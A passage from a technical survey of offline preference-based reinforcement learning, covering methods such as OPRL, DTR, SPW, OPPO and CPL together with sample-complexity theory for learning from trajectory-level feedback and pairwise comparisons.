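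1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short clips and ask someone which of two clips is better.
2. Fit a reward network $\hat r$ to the answers.
3. Use $\hat r$ to label every step in the dataset, including all the steps that nobody compared.
4. Run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled data.

The fit in step 2 minimises

$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left(\sum_{+}\hat r-\sum_{-}\hat r\right)\right)}$$

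where the sum marked $+$ runs over the steps of the preferred clip and the sum marked $-$ over those of the other. The loss is small when the network's totals put the clips in the order that people chose. As in return decomposition, the labels constrain only sums over many steps. They are also scarce, and a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons may have to supply the rewards for a million steps.

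### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding the same amount to every trajectory's return changes neither the comparisons nor the ranking of policies. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but it can change the ranking of policies if episodes can end early.

Suppose a robot can either stop in one step, for a reward of 2, or carry on for three steps that earn 1 each. Carrying on is better because it earns 3 in total. If the fitted reward is 1 too low at every step, stopping appears to earn 1 and carrying on appears to earn 0, so the trained policy stops.

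Comparing whole runs of different lengths would reveal the error. The true rewards predict that people will prefer carrying on 73% of the time, while the shifted rewards predict 27%. But researchers usually compare clips of equal length, which are quick to judge and easy to process.

Shin and colleagues work out how a constant reward affects advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline algorithm that imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with better outcomes. AWR favours longer trajectories when the constant is positive and shorter ones when it is negative. In the simulated hopping task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a positive constant rewards staying upright. A policy trained on this task can therefore do well because of a constant that the comparisons did not determine.

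### Choosing which clips to compare

OPRL tries to ask only useful questions because human answers are expensive. It trains seven reward networks from different random starting points and uses each to predict which clip a person would prefer in many candidate pairs. If a fraction $p$ of the networks predict the first clip, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for a 4–3 split and 0 for a unanimous prediction. OPRL asks a person about the pair with the highest disagreement, retrains the networks and repeats.

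For most of their tests, Shin and colleagues used an oracle, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true return. They chose tasks on which a zero or constant reward led to clearly worse policies, because on many D4RL datasets the reward hardly matters. In two of these tasks, called Maze2D, the policy pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed target. The table gives results after at most 15 comparisons, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true rewards. CQL is an offline algorithm that deliberately underestimates the value of actions missing from the data.

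| Maze and offline algorithm | Random pairs | Pairs with most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze, AWR | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze, AWR | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Small maze, CQL | 87.0 | 54.8 |
| Medium maze, CQL | 41.1 | 33.1 |

With AWR, 15 or fewer answers about which trajectory was better recovered most of the benefit of having true rewards for a million steps. The evidence for asking about pairs on which the learned reward models disagree is weaker. With CQL, randomly chosen pairs gave better results in both mazes. Even with AWR, the advantage in the medium maze shrinks from 15 points to less than 1 when Shin and colleagues use an average that gives less weight to outliers. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

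OPRL can also produce behaviour that no single trajectory in the data shows in full. In the data from an open maze, a ball travelled only between random points. One author compared clips by how well they fitted a counter-clockwise orbit. The offline algorithm used the reward learned from these comparisons to stitch fragments of the trajectories together, and the trained policy circled the maze continuously.

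Shin and colleagues also recorded 1,000 random runs of a modified CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track with a hinged pole that can swing all the way round. The policies learned three behaviours that the random data contained only in short stretches. Out of 200 steps, the number spent balancing the pole rose from 23 to 111, spinning it clockwise from 71 to 128, and spinning it counter-clockwise from 72 to 190. Shin and colleagues do not say whether a person or a program made the comparisons for CartPole.

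Shin and colleagues also recruited six people, who each compared 100 random pairs of clips from the medium maze. Training used 15 comparisons at a time. When all the answers were pooled, choosing pairs by disagreement gave a score of 122.6 and choosing at random gave 122.5, compared with 134.6 for the true rewards. Both scores are about 87 on the scale in the table, almost exactly what the oracle's labels achieved, so the people's answers were about as useful as the oracle's. Choosing by disagreement brought no gain, and Shin and colleagues suspect that the pool of answered questions was too small for the choice to matter. All six participants also succeeded in teaching the orbit.

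### How a small error leads to bad stitching

A reward that puts every compared clip in the right order can still mislead a policy. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a small map. A robot starts at S or T, passes through M or N, and finishes at F or G. Suppose the data contain these four runs:

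| Recorded run | True return |
|---|---|
| S → M → G | 3.5 |
| S → N → F | 1 |
| T → N → G | 4 |
| T → N → F | 2 |

Suppose also that moving from S to N earns 1 and moving from N to G earns 2. The unrecorded route S → N → G would then return 3. From S, the best choice is the recorded route through M.

If the fitted reward for N → G is 3 instead of 2 and all the others are correct, no label contradicts the error, because the only recorded run with that step, T → N → G, already wins all its comparisons. But the stitched route S → N → G will appear to return 4. A policy starting at S will then prefer it to the route through M, and the policy's true return will fall from 3.5 to 3.

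Pessimism about unsupported actions does not prevent this, because both steps of the bad route are in the data and only the learned reward lacks support. Value learning favours steps with overestimated rewards, just as it favours actions with overestimated values.

The remedy proposed by Tu and colleagues, DTR, limits stitching early in training. It builds on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to imitate recorded actions given the return that followed them. Asked for a high return from S, this model considers only the recorded runs through S, so it goes to M. DTR adds a value function $Q$ to this imitation and trains the policy on

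$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\hat a)\right]$$

where $\hat a$ is the policy's action. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows steadily, so the policy imitates good recorded runs first and only later looks for better combinations. DTR also trains three reward networks, rescales the output of each and averages them. The rescaling is there because the raw rewards differed very little from step to step.

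Tu and colleagues tested DTR on nine D4RL datasets, using 2,000 comparisons per dataset from crowdsourced human annotators. There were three datasets for each of three running and hopping robots: *medium* (runs of one partly trained policy), *medium-replay* (all runs recorded while training a policy to that level) and *medium-expert* (a mix of medium and expert runs). D4RL scores are close to 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert.

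DTR averaged 82.9. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm, averaged 73.3 in the plain two-stage procedure, and a Decision Transformer with the same kind of learned reward averaged 67.5. Almost half of DTR's lead over IQL comes from one dataset, Hopper-medium, where DTR scored 90.7 and IQL scored 50.8. On a simulated robot hand, DTR averaged 49.1 and IQL averaged 38.1.

Tu and colleagues describe DTR's results as comparable to those from training on the true rewards, though they show this only in a graph. For each environment, they also tuned the maximum of $\lambda$ and the length of history the policy sees for the best performance, which requires trial runs that an offline user doesn't have.

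A stricter remedy is to forbid actions far from the recorded ones. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRC, which first trains a policy to copy the data, then lets the final policy change each component of the copied action by no more than a fixed amount. The experiments used a million comparisons per dataset, generated from the true rewards with errors at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. On the same nine kinds of D4RL data, PRC averaged 74.4, while IQL averaged 65.3 with rewards learned from the comparisons and 81.2 with the true rewards.

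PRC therefore closed more than half of the gap, but its final stage appears to try out actions in the simulator, an advantage that an offline method should not have, using the learned reward in place of the true one. The reported scores are also those of the best policy found at any point in training. The two IQL results may be more informative, since they show that a policy trained on even a million comparisons can still fall well short of one trained on true rewards.

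### Finding the steps that mattered

Fitting comparisons often produces very similar rewards, like those Tu and colleagues had to rescale. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots the learned rewards for a robot arm putting the lid on a box. The learned reward was almost flat during a clip in which the true reward varied sharply.

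The Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gap between two clips' total predicted rewards after the preferred clip has the higher total, but its gradient shrinks quickly. At a gap of 5, the gradient is about 75 times smaller than at a gap of 0. For 50-step clips, an average difference of 0.1 per step produces that gap. The network can therefore fit the labels without learning which steps were decisive.

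Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), gets this information from an expert demonstration. For each step $t$ of a compared clip, it finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. It then gives each step a weight and replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted one:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{-d_k/\tau}},\qquad R=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

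The setting $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. At $\tau=0.7$, which worked best, a two-step clip with distances of 0 and 1.4 gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The comparison then mainly affects the reward learned for the step that resembles the expert's.

SPW's guess about which steps matter can be wrong. A disastrous mistake probably doesn't resemble anything in the demonstration, so SPW gives it little weight even if that mistake decided the comparison. The weights in each clip add up to 1, so adding a constant to every reward adds the same amount to any clip, whatever its length. Even comparisons between runs of different lengths would therefore no longer reveal the constant.

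Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World, with one demonstration and either 100 or 200 comparisons. They avoided D4RL because policies can score well there even when trained on a wrong reward. All methods used IQL to train the policy. Averaged over the eight tasks, the plain two-stage procedure succeeded in 45% of attempts with 100 comparisons and 42% with 200, so doubling the labels did not help. SPW's success rate rose from 62% to 69%. Copying the single demonstration worked poorly on most tasks, so the comparisons did contribute to SPW's results.

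In a smaller test, experienced annotators made 200 comparisons for each of two tasks. Policies trained with SPW put the lid on the box in 56% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70%. Policies trained with Preference Transformer, which is designed to learn the important moments from the comparisons alone, succeeded in 19% and 39%. The annotators judged clips from policies of different skill levels, which may have made the choices easier than with random clips. Gao and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained on the true rewards, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

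### Rankings that came from the true returns

*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) does make that comparison. It studies video games, where studios have a lot of recorded play but no reward that describes good or enjoyable behaviour. The method ranks some of the trajectories, fits a reward to pairs of clips from them using the Bradley-Terry loss, and labels the whole dataset with that reward. It then trains the policy with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that balances high estimated value against staying close to the recorded actions.

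Across twelve D4RL datasets and one game, TROFI's scores add up to 1,051.9, compared with 1,026.4 for the same algorithm with the true rewards. A higher total is surprising because rankings contain less information than the true rewards. Part of the explanation is that Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 100%, 50%, 10% and 5% of the trajectories, then used the best result for each dataset in the total. When the same percentage is used for every dataset, the D4RL scores add up to between 960 and 987, compared with 992 for the true rewards.

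That is still close, and ranking only 5% of the trajectories reduced performance very little. The results varied a lot between datasets. On Hopper-medium, TROFI scored 80.3 against 59.3 for the true rewards, and on Walker2d-medium-replay it scored 52.7 against 78.1. Sestini and colleagues suggest that a learned reward can be easier to predict than the true one, which makes the value function more accurate. In the game, plain imitation of the data scored 33.8, TROFI 34.5 and the true rewards 34.4, so this test could hardly have shown a difference.

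In these experiments, Sestini and colleagues ranked the trajectories by their true return, as a stand-in for human judgement. Their results show what a reliable ranking can achieve, but a game designer judging whether a character's behaviour is enjoyable would be less consistent and might care about qualities that no sum of rewards captures.

### Skipping the reward

Some methods avoid these problems by not fitting a reward at all. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPPO, in which one network summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers $z$, and a policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the state and $z$. OPPO also learns an ideal summary $z^*$. For each comparison, it moves $z^*$ towards the preferred trajectory's summary and away from the other's, and adjusts the summaries themselves to make this easier. After training, the policy acts with $z$ fixed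 at $z^*$.

OPPO does not need returns to be sums of per-step rewards, because a summary can describe qualities of a whole run. Unlike a Decision Transformer, it also doesn't need the user to choose a target return. But it learns no reward that can be inspected or reused, and no value function to compare parts of different runs. Tu and colleagues argue that methods of this kind struggle to do better than their data because they lack generalisation. Kang and colleagues have some evidence against this. On nine D4RL datasets, the policy's scores added up to 717.7 when it used $z^*$ and 581.9 when it used the summary of the best recorded trajectory.

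A program generated the comparisons in that test. A Decision Transformer trained on the true rewards scored 714.5, and one trained on rewards learned from the comparisons scored 683.0. However, OPPO had plenty of labels. On the three Hopper datasets, cutting the number of labels from 50,000 to 500 lowered its total score from 283 to 251.

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) starts from a criticism of how researchers usually apply the Bradley-Terry model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task that pays a reward only at the goal. One clip shows a robot moving towards the goal and another shows it moving away, but the robot reaches the goal in neither. Both clips have a return of zero, so the usual model predicts a 50-50 choice, although people would clearly prefer the first clip.

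Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that people judge regret, which is how much worse each action is than what the best policy would have done. In a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy, the negative of this regret equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness counts. This means the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the reward. Leaving out discounting, CPL trains the policy to minimise

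$$-\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\left(\sum_{+}\log\pi(a\mid s)-\sum_{-}\log\pi(a\mid s)\right)\right)}$$

For example, let $\alpha=1$ and suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the two actions in the other clip probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5. The products are 0.25 and 0.125, so the model predicts that people will choose the preferred clip two times out of three.

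The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so no constant can be added. CPL also doesn't need a value function. Direct preference optimization, a popular way to train language models on comparisons, is the special case of CPL in which each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same state.

But the loss does not limit how much probability the policy gives to actions missing from the data. Dividing all four probabilities in the example by ten leaves the ratio of the products, and therefore the loss, unchanged. At least 90% of the probability in each state can then go to actions that nobody has tried. Hejna and colleagues give the rejected clip slightly less weight, so that the loss is lower when recorded actions keep a high probability. They also first train the policy to imitate the data, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

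On six Meta-World tasks, CPL generally did better than IQL with a learned reward when the policy received exact positions, and about as well when it received images and few comparisons. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with IQL, and CPL used less than a quarter as many parameters. Hejna and colleagues generated the labels from the estimated regret of an expert policy, which suited CPL's assumptions, but they also gave IQL an approximation of the same quantity to learn from, which should have helped it.

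Kang et al. and Hejna et al. also both used a public set of human comparisons, with 100 answers for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset. In the table, the first three columns of scores come from Kang et al. and the CPL scores come from Hejna et al., so small differences between the two sets of scores mean little.

| Dataset | IQL, true rewards | IQL, rewards from Preference Transformer | OPPO | CPL |
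|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-expert | 73.6 | 69.0 | 107.8 | 109.1 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 83.1 | 84.5 | 93.1 | 72.4 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 107.8 | 110.1 | 106.4 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 73.1 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 48.3 |

OPPO matched or beat IQL with true rewards on most of these datasets, though its biggest lead was on Hopper-medium-expert, where IQL's score varied by about 40 points between training runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kang and colleagues list a score of 91.5 for IQL on that dataset. They also tested OPPO with human comparisons on Robomimic's cube and can tasks, where its scores totaled 355, against 314 for IQL with the true rewards.

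CPL did well on the medium-expert data but poorly on Walker2d-medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels may be the cause, because one person produced them by following rules planned in advance, and those rules may not reflect regret. OPPO and IQL did much better with comparisons from the same collection, so the labels contained useful information. If the explanation is right, CPL did poorly because its model of how people choose did not fit this person.

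## How much more data trajectory-level feedback requires

A dataset with one label per trajectory contains much less information about rewards than one with a label per step, so learning from it should take more trajectories. If the return is a sum of per-step rewards, the extra data needed grows only as a power of the horizon $H$. If the score depends on the steps in some other way, the number of trajectories needed can double with every step added to the task.

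### Two measures of coverage

Both results depend on what the data must cover. Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the target policy, and write $P_\pi(h,s,a)$ for the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The concentrability coefficient described earlier compares single states and actions, so its full name is the *state-action concentrability coefficient*:

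$$C_{sa}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{P_\pi(h,s,a)}{P_\mu(h,s,a)}$$

The *trajectory concentrability coefficient* compares the probabilities of whole runs instead:

$$C_{traj}(\pi)=\max_{\tau}\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}$$

Suppose a run has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the state is the step number. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, while the target policy always takes one particular action at each step. The behaviour policy matches the target's action at any given step half the time, so $C_{sa}=2$. But it matches all 20 actions with probability $2^{-20}$, so $C_{traj}=2^{20}$, or just over a million.

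The trajectory coefficient is always at least as large as the state-action coefficient. Many trajectories pass through the same state and action, and adding up their probabilities can't produce a larger ratio than the largest ratio for any single trajectory. The gap between the coefficients also makes stitching worthwhile, since a dataset can contain every step of a good trajectory without containing the whole trajectory.

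Trajectory coverage can be good enough when episodes are short. If the behaviour policy picks the target policy's action 90% of the time, $C_{traj}$ is only 8.2 for 20 steps, but about $6\times10^{45}$ for 1,000 steps. $C_{sa}$ is 1.1 in both cases.

### Why a fitted reward can work for a new policy

Let $f(s,a) = \hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)$ be the error of a fitted reward at one step, and let $f(\tau)$ be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Least-squares fitting makes $f(\tau)$ small on the recorded trajectories. The new policy will produce different trajectories, and step errors that cancelled in the recorded ones may not cancel in these.

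For example, suppose the fitted reward is 0.5 too high for a fast approach to the cup and 0.5 too low for a gentle grip. The fitted total is then correct for every run that combines the two, but a policy that combines the fast approach with a firm grip would look 0.5 better than it is. The obvious bound on such errors is the error on the data multiplied by $C_{traj}$, which is too loose to be useful if $C_{traj}$ is a million.

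Jia and colleagues prove that $C_{sa}$ is enough. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that, for some constant $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[f(\tau)^2\right]\le c\,H^3\,C_{sa}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[f(\tau)^2\right]$$

This is because the behaviour policy chooses the grip from the current state alone, regardless of how the arm got there. If fast and slow approaches lead to the same state, and the data include both grips from that state, then some recorded runs must combine the fast approach with the firm grip, and the error can be detected from the total rewards of those runs.

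The proof extends this idea to whole trajectories:

1. Take a state $s$ that recorded runs visit often. Once the run is in $s$, what happens next is independent of what happened before. If the error accumulated after $s$ varied a lot between runs, it could not keep cancelling the error from before $s$, and the totals would often be wrong. Since the totals are nearly right, the error after $s$ must be almost the same in nearly every run through $s$. The same argument applies to the error before $s$.
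2. These two errors must also add up to about zero. Call the error before $s$ $\varphi(s)$, so the error after $s$ is about $-\varphi(s)$.
3. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the accumulated error changes from $\varphi(s)$ to $\varphi(s')$. The error of that one step is therefore $f(s,a)\approx\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)$.
4. Transitions that break this pattern are rare in the data. The new policy makes each of them at most $C_{sa}$ times as often, so the chance of meeting one anywhere in a run grows by a factor of at most $H\,C_{sa}$.
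5. On a run without such transitions, the differences $\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)$ cancel one after another. What remains is a small error per step, which adds up to at most $H$ times that error.

The fourth step contributes one factor of $H$. The fifth contributes two, because the lemma concerns squared errors.

The fitted reward can still be badly wrong at individual steps. The undetermined constant $c$ in the earlier two-step example is a harmless error of this form, with $\varphi=c$ at the second step. Under the lemma's assumptions, any large errors that remain after a good fit to the totals are of this harmless kind, except at states that are rare in the data.

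### The bound and its assumptions

Suppose the true reward is one of $|\mathcal R|$ candidate functions and the totals range from 0 to 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected return under the true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under the fitted one. Jia and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$\left|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\le c\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

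where $n$ is the number of trajectories. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many.

The bound supports the basic form of return decomposition, which fits the reward on one half of the dataset and trains the policy on the other. With a single fitted reward, the guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that the algorithm might return. Jia and colleagues also analyse a pessimistic version that chooses a separate reward for each policy it considers. Its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

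They conclude that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from per-step rewards, apart from powers of $H$, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. The statistical result holds only if the return is a sum of per-step rewards, the candidate reward functions include the true one, and the states are Markov, meaning the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. The analysis also assumes the recorded totals are exact.

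The condition on states limits the result most. Jia and colleagues note that for a language model, whose state is usually all the text so far, $C_{sa}$ is essentially the same as $C_{traj}$. The theorem still holds for language models, the application that motivated it, but it loses its main advantage there.

The argument also requires the data to come from one policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, and pooled data can violate this. Suppose one operator always performs AA and another always performs BB, and each supplies half of the runs. Each action appears in half of the runs at each step, so $C_{sa}=2$ for a policy that performs AB. Suppose also that the fitted reward is 1 too high for A and 1 too low for B at step one, and the reverse at step two. The totals for AA and BB are then correct, but the total for AB is wrong by 2, whereas the lemma would give an error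 of zero.

It fails because the first action reveals which operator is in control and so helps predict the second, while the state records only the step number. Many offline datasets pool data from several policies, including D4RL's medium-expert data and Robomimic's demonstrations from several people. The guarantee does not strictly apply to these datasets unless the state identifies which policy or person produced each trajectory. If the state does include this, the data may not cover a policy that switches between operators at all.

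### The cost of one label per run

Ren and Xie ask exactly how much the missing per-step rewards cost. Their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), improves a policy over many rounds. In each round it evaluates the current policy $\pi$ by choosing a value function $f$ and a reward function $r$ together, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal L^{\mathrm{BE}}(\pi,r,f)+\beta\,\mathcal L^{\mathrm{RM}}(r)$$

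The three terms have different purposes:

- $\mathcal L(\pi,f)$ measures how much higher $f$ rates the policy's actions than the recorded ones. Minimising it makes the policy look as bad as the other two terms allow.
- $\mathcal L^{\mathrm{BE}}$ is the Bellman error, the amount by which $f$ fails to satisfy the Bellman equation with $r$ as the reward. It includes a correction that removes the part of the squared error caused by random next states.
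- $\mathcal L^{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the squared difference between the recorded totals and the totals that $r$ predicts, as in ordinary return decomposition.

The setting $\beta$ controls how closely $f$ and $r$ must fit the data. OPAC then multiplies the policy's probability of each action by $e^{f(s,a)/\eta}$, which makes highly rated actions more likely. The setting $\eta$ controls the size of this update. The final policy uses one policy, drawn at random from all the rounds, for a whole run.

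This makes OPAC pessimistic about rewards as well as values. If the dataset holds only AA and BB, each with a return of 1, and per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1, then AB's true return could be anything from 0 to 2. With a large $\beta$, OPAC estimates it as close to 0 and ranks AB below the recorded runs. PARTED has a similar effect, but it fits one reward and subtracts a penalty for uncertain credit. OPAC needs no separate penalty, but it has to find the best pair of functions exactly in every round, which is rarely possible with neural networks. It is therefore more useful for proving what can be learned from the data than as a practical method.

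For per-step rewards between 0 and 1, Ren and Xie prove that OPAC gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's expected return with about

$$n\approx\frac{H^4\,C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, ignoring logarithms, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The class of value functions must be rich enough to contain the result of a Bellman update for every candidate reward and policy. They also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The known lower bound with per-step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they put the cost of having only one label per run at one extra factor of $H$.

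Longer runs also have larger returns, so it can be more natural to aim for a fixed percentage of the maximum return. The number of trajectories needed then grows as $H^2$ with one label per run and as $H$ with per-step rewards, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the first number and doubles the second.

The two papers scale returns differently, so their exponents are not directly comparable. Jia and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and their bound corresponds to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. In Ren and Xie's units the same error is $H$ times as large, so the earlier bound becomes $H^5/\varepsilon^2$. The newer bound is therefore better by a factor of $H$, even though its exponent looks worse. Ren and Xie use a sharper change-of-measure lemma from *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which bounds the squared average error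 with a factor of $H$ instead of $H^3$.

### Where the difficulty comes from

To prove the lower bound, Ren and Xie use the kind of problem described above, in which the state is the step number and the behaviour policy flips a fair coin. At each step one action has a reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, for some small gap $\Delta$. The learner has to find the better action at every step. There is nothing to learn about transitions, and coverage is excellent.

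The labels, however, are very noisy. Each label is either 0 or $H$, and the probability of $H$ is the run's return divided by $H$. The label's expected value therefore equals the return, but a typical return is near $H/2$, so a single label usually differs from the return by about $H/2$. Switching one action from worse to better raises the probability of $H$ by only $\Delta/H$.

Label noise affects the amount of data required as much as the missing rewards do. The table shows how this amount changes on the same chain. Ren and Xie prove the result in the third row, and similar calculations give the others.

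| What the dataset records | Trajectories needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| A random 0 or 1 at every step, with the right average | order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Only the sum of those random rewards | order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| A single label of 0 or $H$ | order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The exact expected total | slightly more than $H$, for any $\varepsilon$ |

On this chain, replacing noisy per-step rewards with their sum multiplies the data needed by $H$, and replacing them with an all-or-nothing label multiplies it by $H^2$. The exact total makes the problem easy, because each run supplies an exact equation and there are only about $H$ unknowns. Ren and Xie get a single factor of $H$ by comparing the worst case for each kind of feedback, and the hardest problems with per-step rewards also involve uncertain transitions, which this chain lacks. The amount of extra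 data needed in practice therefore depends on the label. A metered total, such as the energy a car used, may be close to the last row, while a single thumbs up that only loosely tracks quality is closer to the third row.

The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than their exponents do, because OPAC's upper bound leaves out the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The chain can have $2^H$ candidates, whose logarithm is about $0.7H$, so OPAC's guarantee there is of order $H^5/\varepsilon^2$.

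The constant in the lower bound is tiny. For $H=100$, the theorem applies to datasets of at least 640,000 trajectories, and at 640,000 it guarantees only that the expected loss is at least 0.012 out of a possible return of 100. The theorem shows how the data requirement grows with the horizon, but not how much data a particular project should collect.

### Comparisons in place of totals

OPAC can also learn from pairwise preferences. The only change is that the squared error on the totals becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, here with a setting $\gamma$ for how reliably people choose the better run. The trajectories needed still grow as $H^4C_{sa}(\pi^*)/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a factor that Ren and Xie treat as a constant of the preference model. Its main part is

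$$1+\frac{1}{\alpha},\qquad \frac{1}{\alpha}=\frac{2}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\left(1+e^{\gamma H}\right)^2}{e^{\gamma H}}$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $H=10$, this factor is about 44,000, and it grows exponentially with run length. When the gap in return is wide, people choose almost unanimously, so their choices give little information about its size. Lowering $\gamma$, which makes people's choices less reliable, reduces the factor at first, but the choices soon become too random. Even at the best value of $\gamma$, the factor is at least $4.5H^2$, so in this bound, comparisons require considerably more data than totals.

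Jia and colleagues get a similar result. If returns range from 0 to $V_{\max}$, their error bound contains the factor $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$. Raising $V_{\max}$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 218. They describe this exponential dependence as a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model and say it appears throughout related work.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and easy problems can need far less data. Shin and colleagues used at most 15 comparisons to recover most of the benefit of true rewards in a maze. The theory suggests choosing pairs of runs that are similar in quality, since those are the pairs people disagree about.

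The same paper by Jia and colleagues covers direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model. For deterministic environments with Markov states, such as some robot tasks, they replace trajectory coverage in the main term of the bound with state-action coverage. They still assume a loose limit on trajectory coverage, namely that no trajectory's probability under a candidate policy differs from its probability under the behaviour policy by more than a factor of $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy.

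### When every step must succeed

All of these bounds assume that the return is a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie give an example where it is not. Each of $H$ steps has one right action and one wrong action, the behaviour policy chooses between them with equal probability, and the only label is the run's score, which is 1 if every action was right and 0 otherwise.

For any learner, there is some combination for which the expected loss after $n$ recorded runs is at least

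$$\frac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right)$$

With $H=20$ and $n=100{,}000$, $n\,2^{1-H}$ is 0.19 and the bound is about 0.20, where the best policy scores 1. The bound is lower than the actual loss because the proof considers only two possible combinations at a time. There is a 91% chance that none of the 100,000 runs opens the lock. Every label is then 0, and the learner can only rule out the combinations it has seen and guess among the remaining 950,000 or so. If the combination is random, the expected loss is therefore about 0.91.

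If the dataset recorded whether each step succeeded, one run would be enough, because each result would show which of the two actions was right.

Good state-action coverage does not help here. The right action appears in half of the runs at every step, so $C_{sa}$ is still 2, but taking it changes a run's label only if the other 19 actions are right too. When rewards add up, by contrast, a better action raises the average score of the runs that contain it, whatever happens at the other steps. State-action coverage guarantees that the right actions are in the data, but not that the labels distinguish them from the wrong ones. The trajectory coefficient, $2^{20}$, does reflect the difficulty.

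If the state includes a flag that shows whether any step has failed so far, the final state determines the score. The task is then an ordinary Markov decision process with a terminal reward, and the return is a sum again. The data also become more informative, because the flag shows where each run first failed. Half of the runs fail at the first step, which reveals the first right action, half of the rest fail at the second, and so on. Among 100,000 random runs, the best one typically gets about the first 17 steps right, and its failure at the next step reveals that step's right action too. The learner then has to guess only about two steps, so its chance of opening the lock is around one in four instead of one in a million.

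Random data is still insufficient for long tasks when the state includes the flag. Learning the last step requires a run that gets the first 19 right, which happens about once in half a million attempts. State-action coverage now reflects this, as adding the flag raises $C_{sa}$ from 2 to $2^{20}$. If the behaviour policy takes the right action 90% of the time, $C_{sa}$ is only 8.2, and about one run in eight opens the lock.

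In practice, a state often contains such a flag without anyone designing it. If a robot drops the cup in the third stage of a task, later camera images show the cup on the floor. The lock example applies to tasks whose early mistakes don't show in later states, such as a wrong machine setting that nobody notices until the finished part fails inspection. For those tasks, recording intermediate failures could be more useful than collecting many more runs.

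### Scores that are not sums but can still be learned

Some scores are not sums but still allow efficient learning. Ren and Xie consider scores that combine per-step rewards by a known rule $\sigma$, and define two coefficients that indicate when the number of trajectories stays manageable. Take two candidate reward functions, $r$ and $r'$, and let $D(r,r')$ be the average squared difference between them on the data, added up over the steps. The *reward process coefficient* compares this with the difference in the scores:

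$$\kappa_\mu(\sigma)=\sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{D(r,r')}{\mathbb E_\mu\left[\left(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r')\right)^2\right]}$$

Here $R(\tau;r)$ is the score that $r$ gives to trajectory $\tau$. If $\kappa$ is large, very different rewards produce almost the same labels, so the labels can't identify the right one. In the 20-step lock, $\kappa$ is more than ten million.

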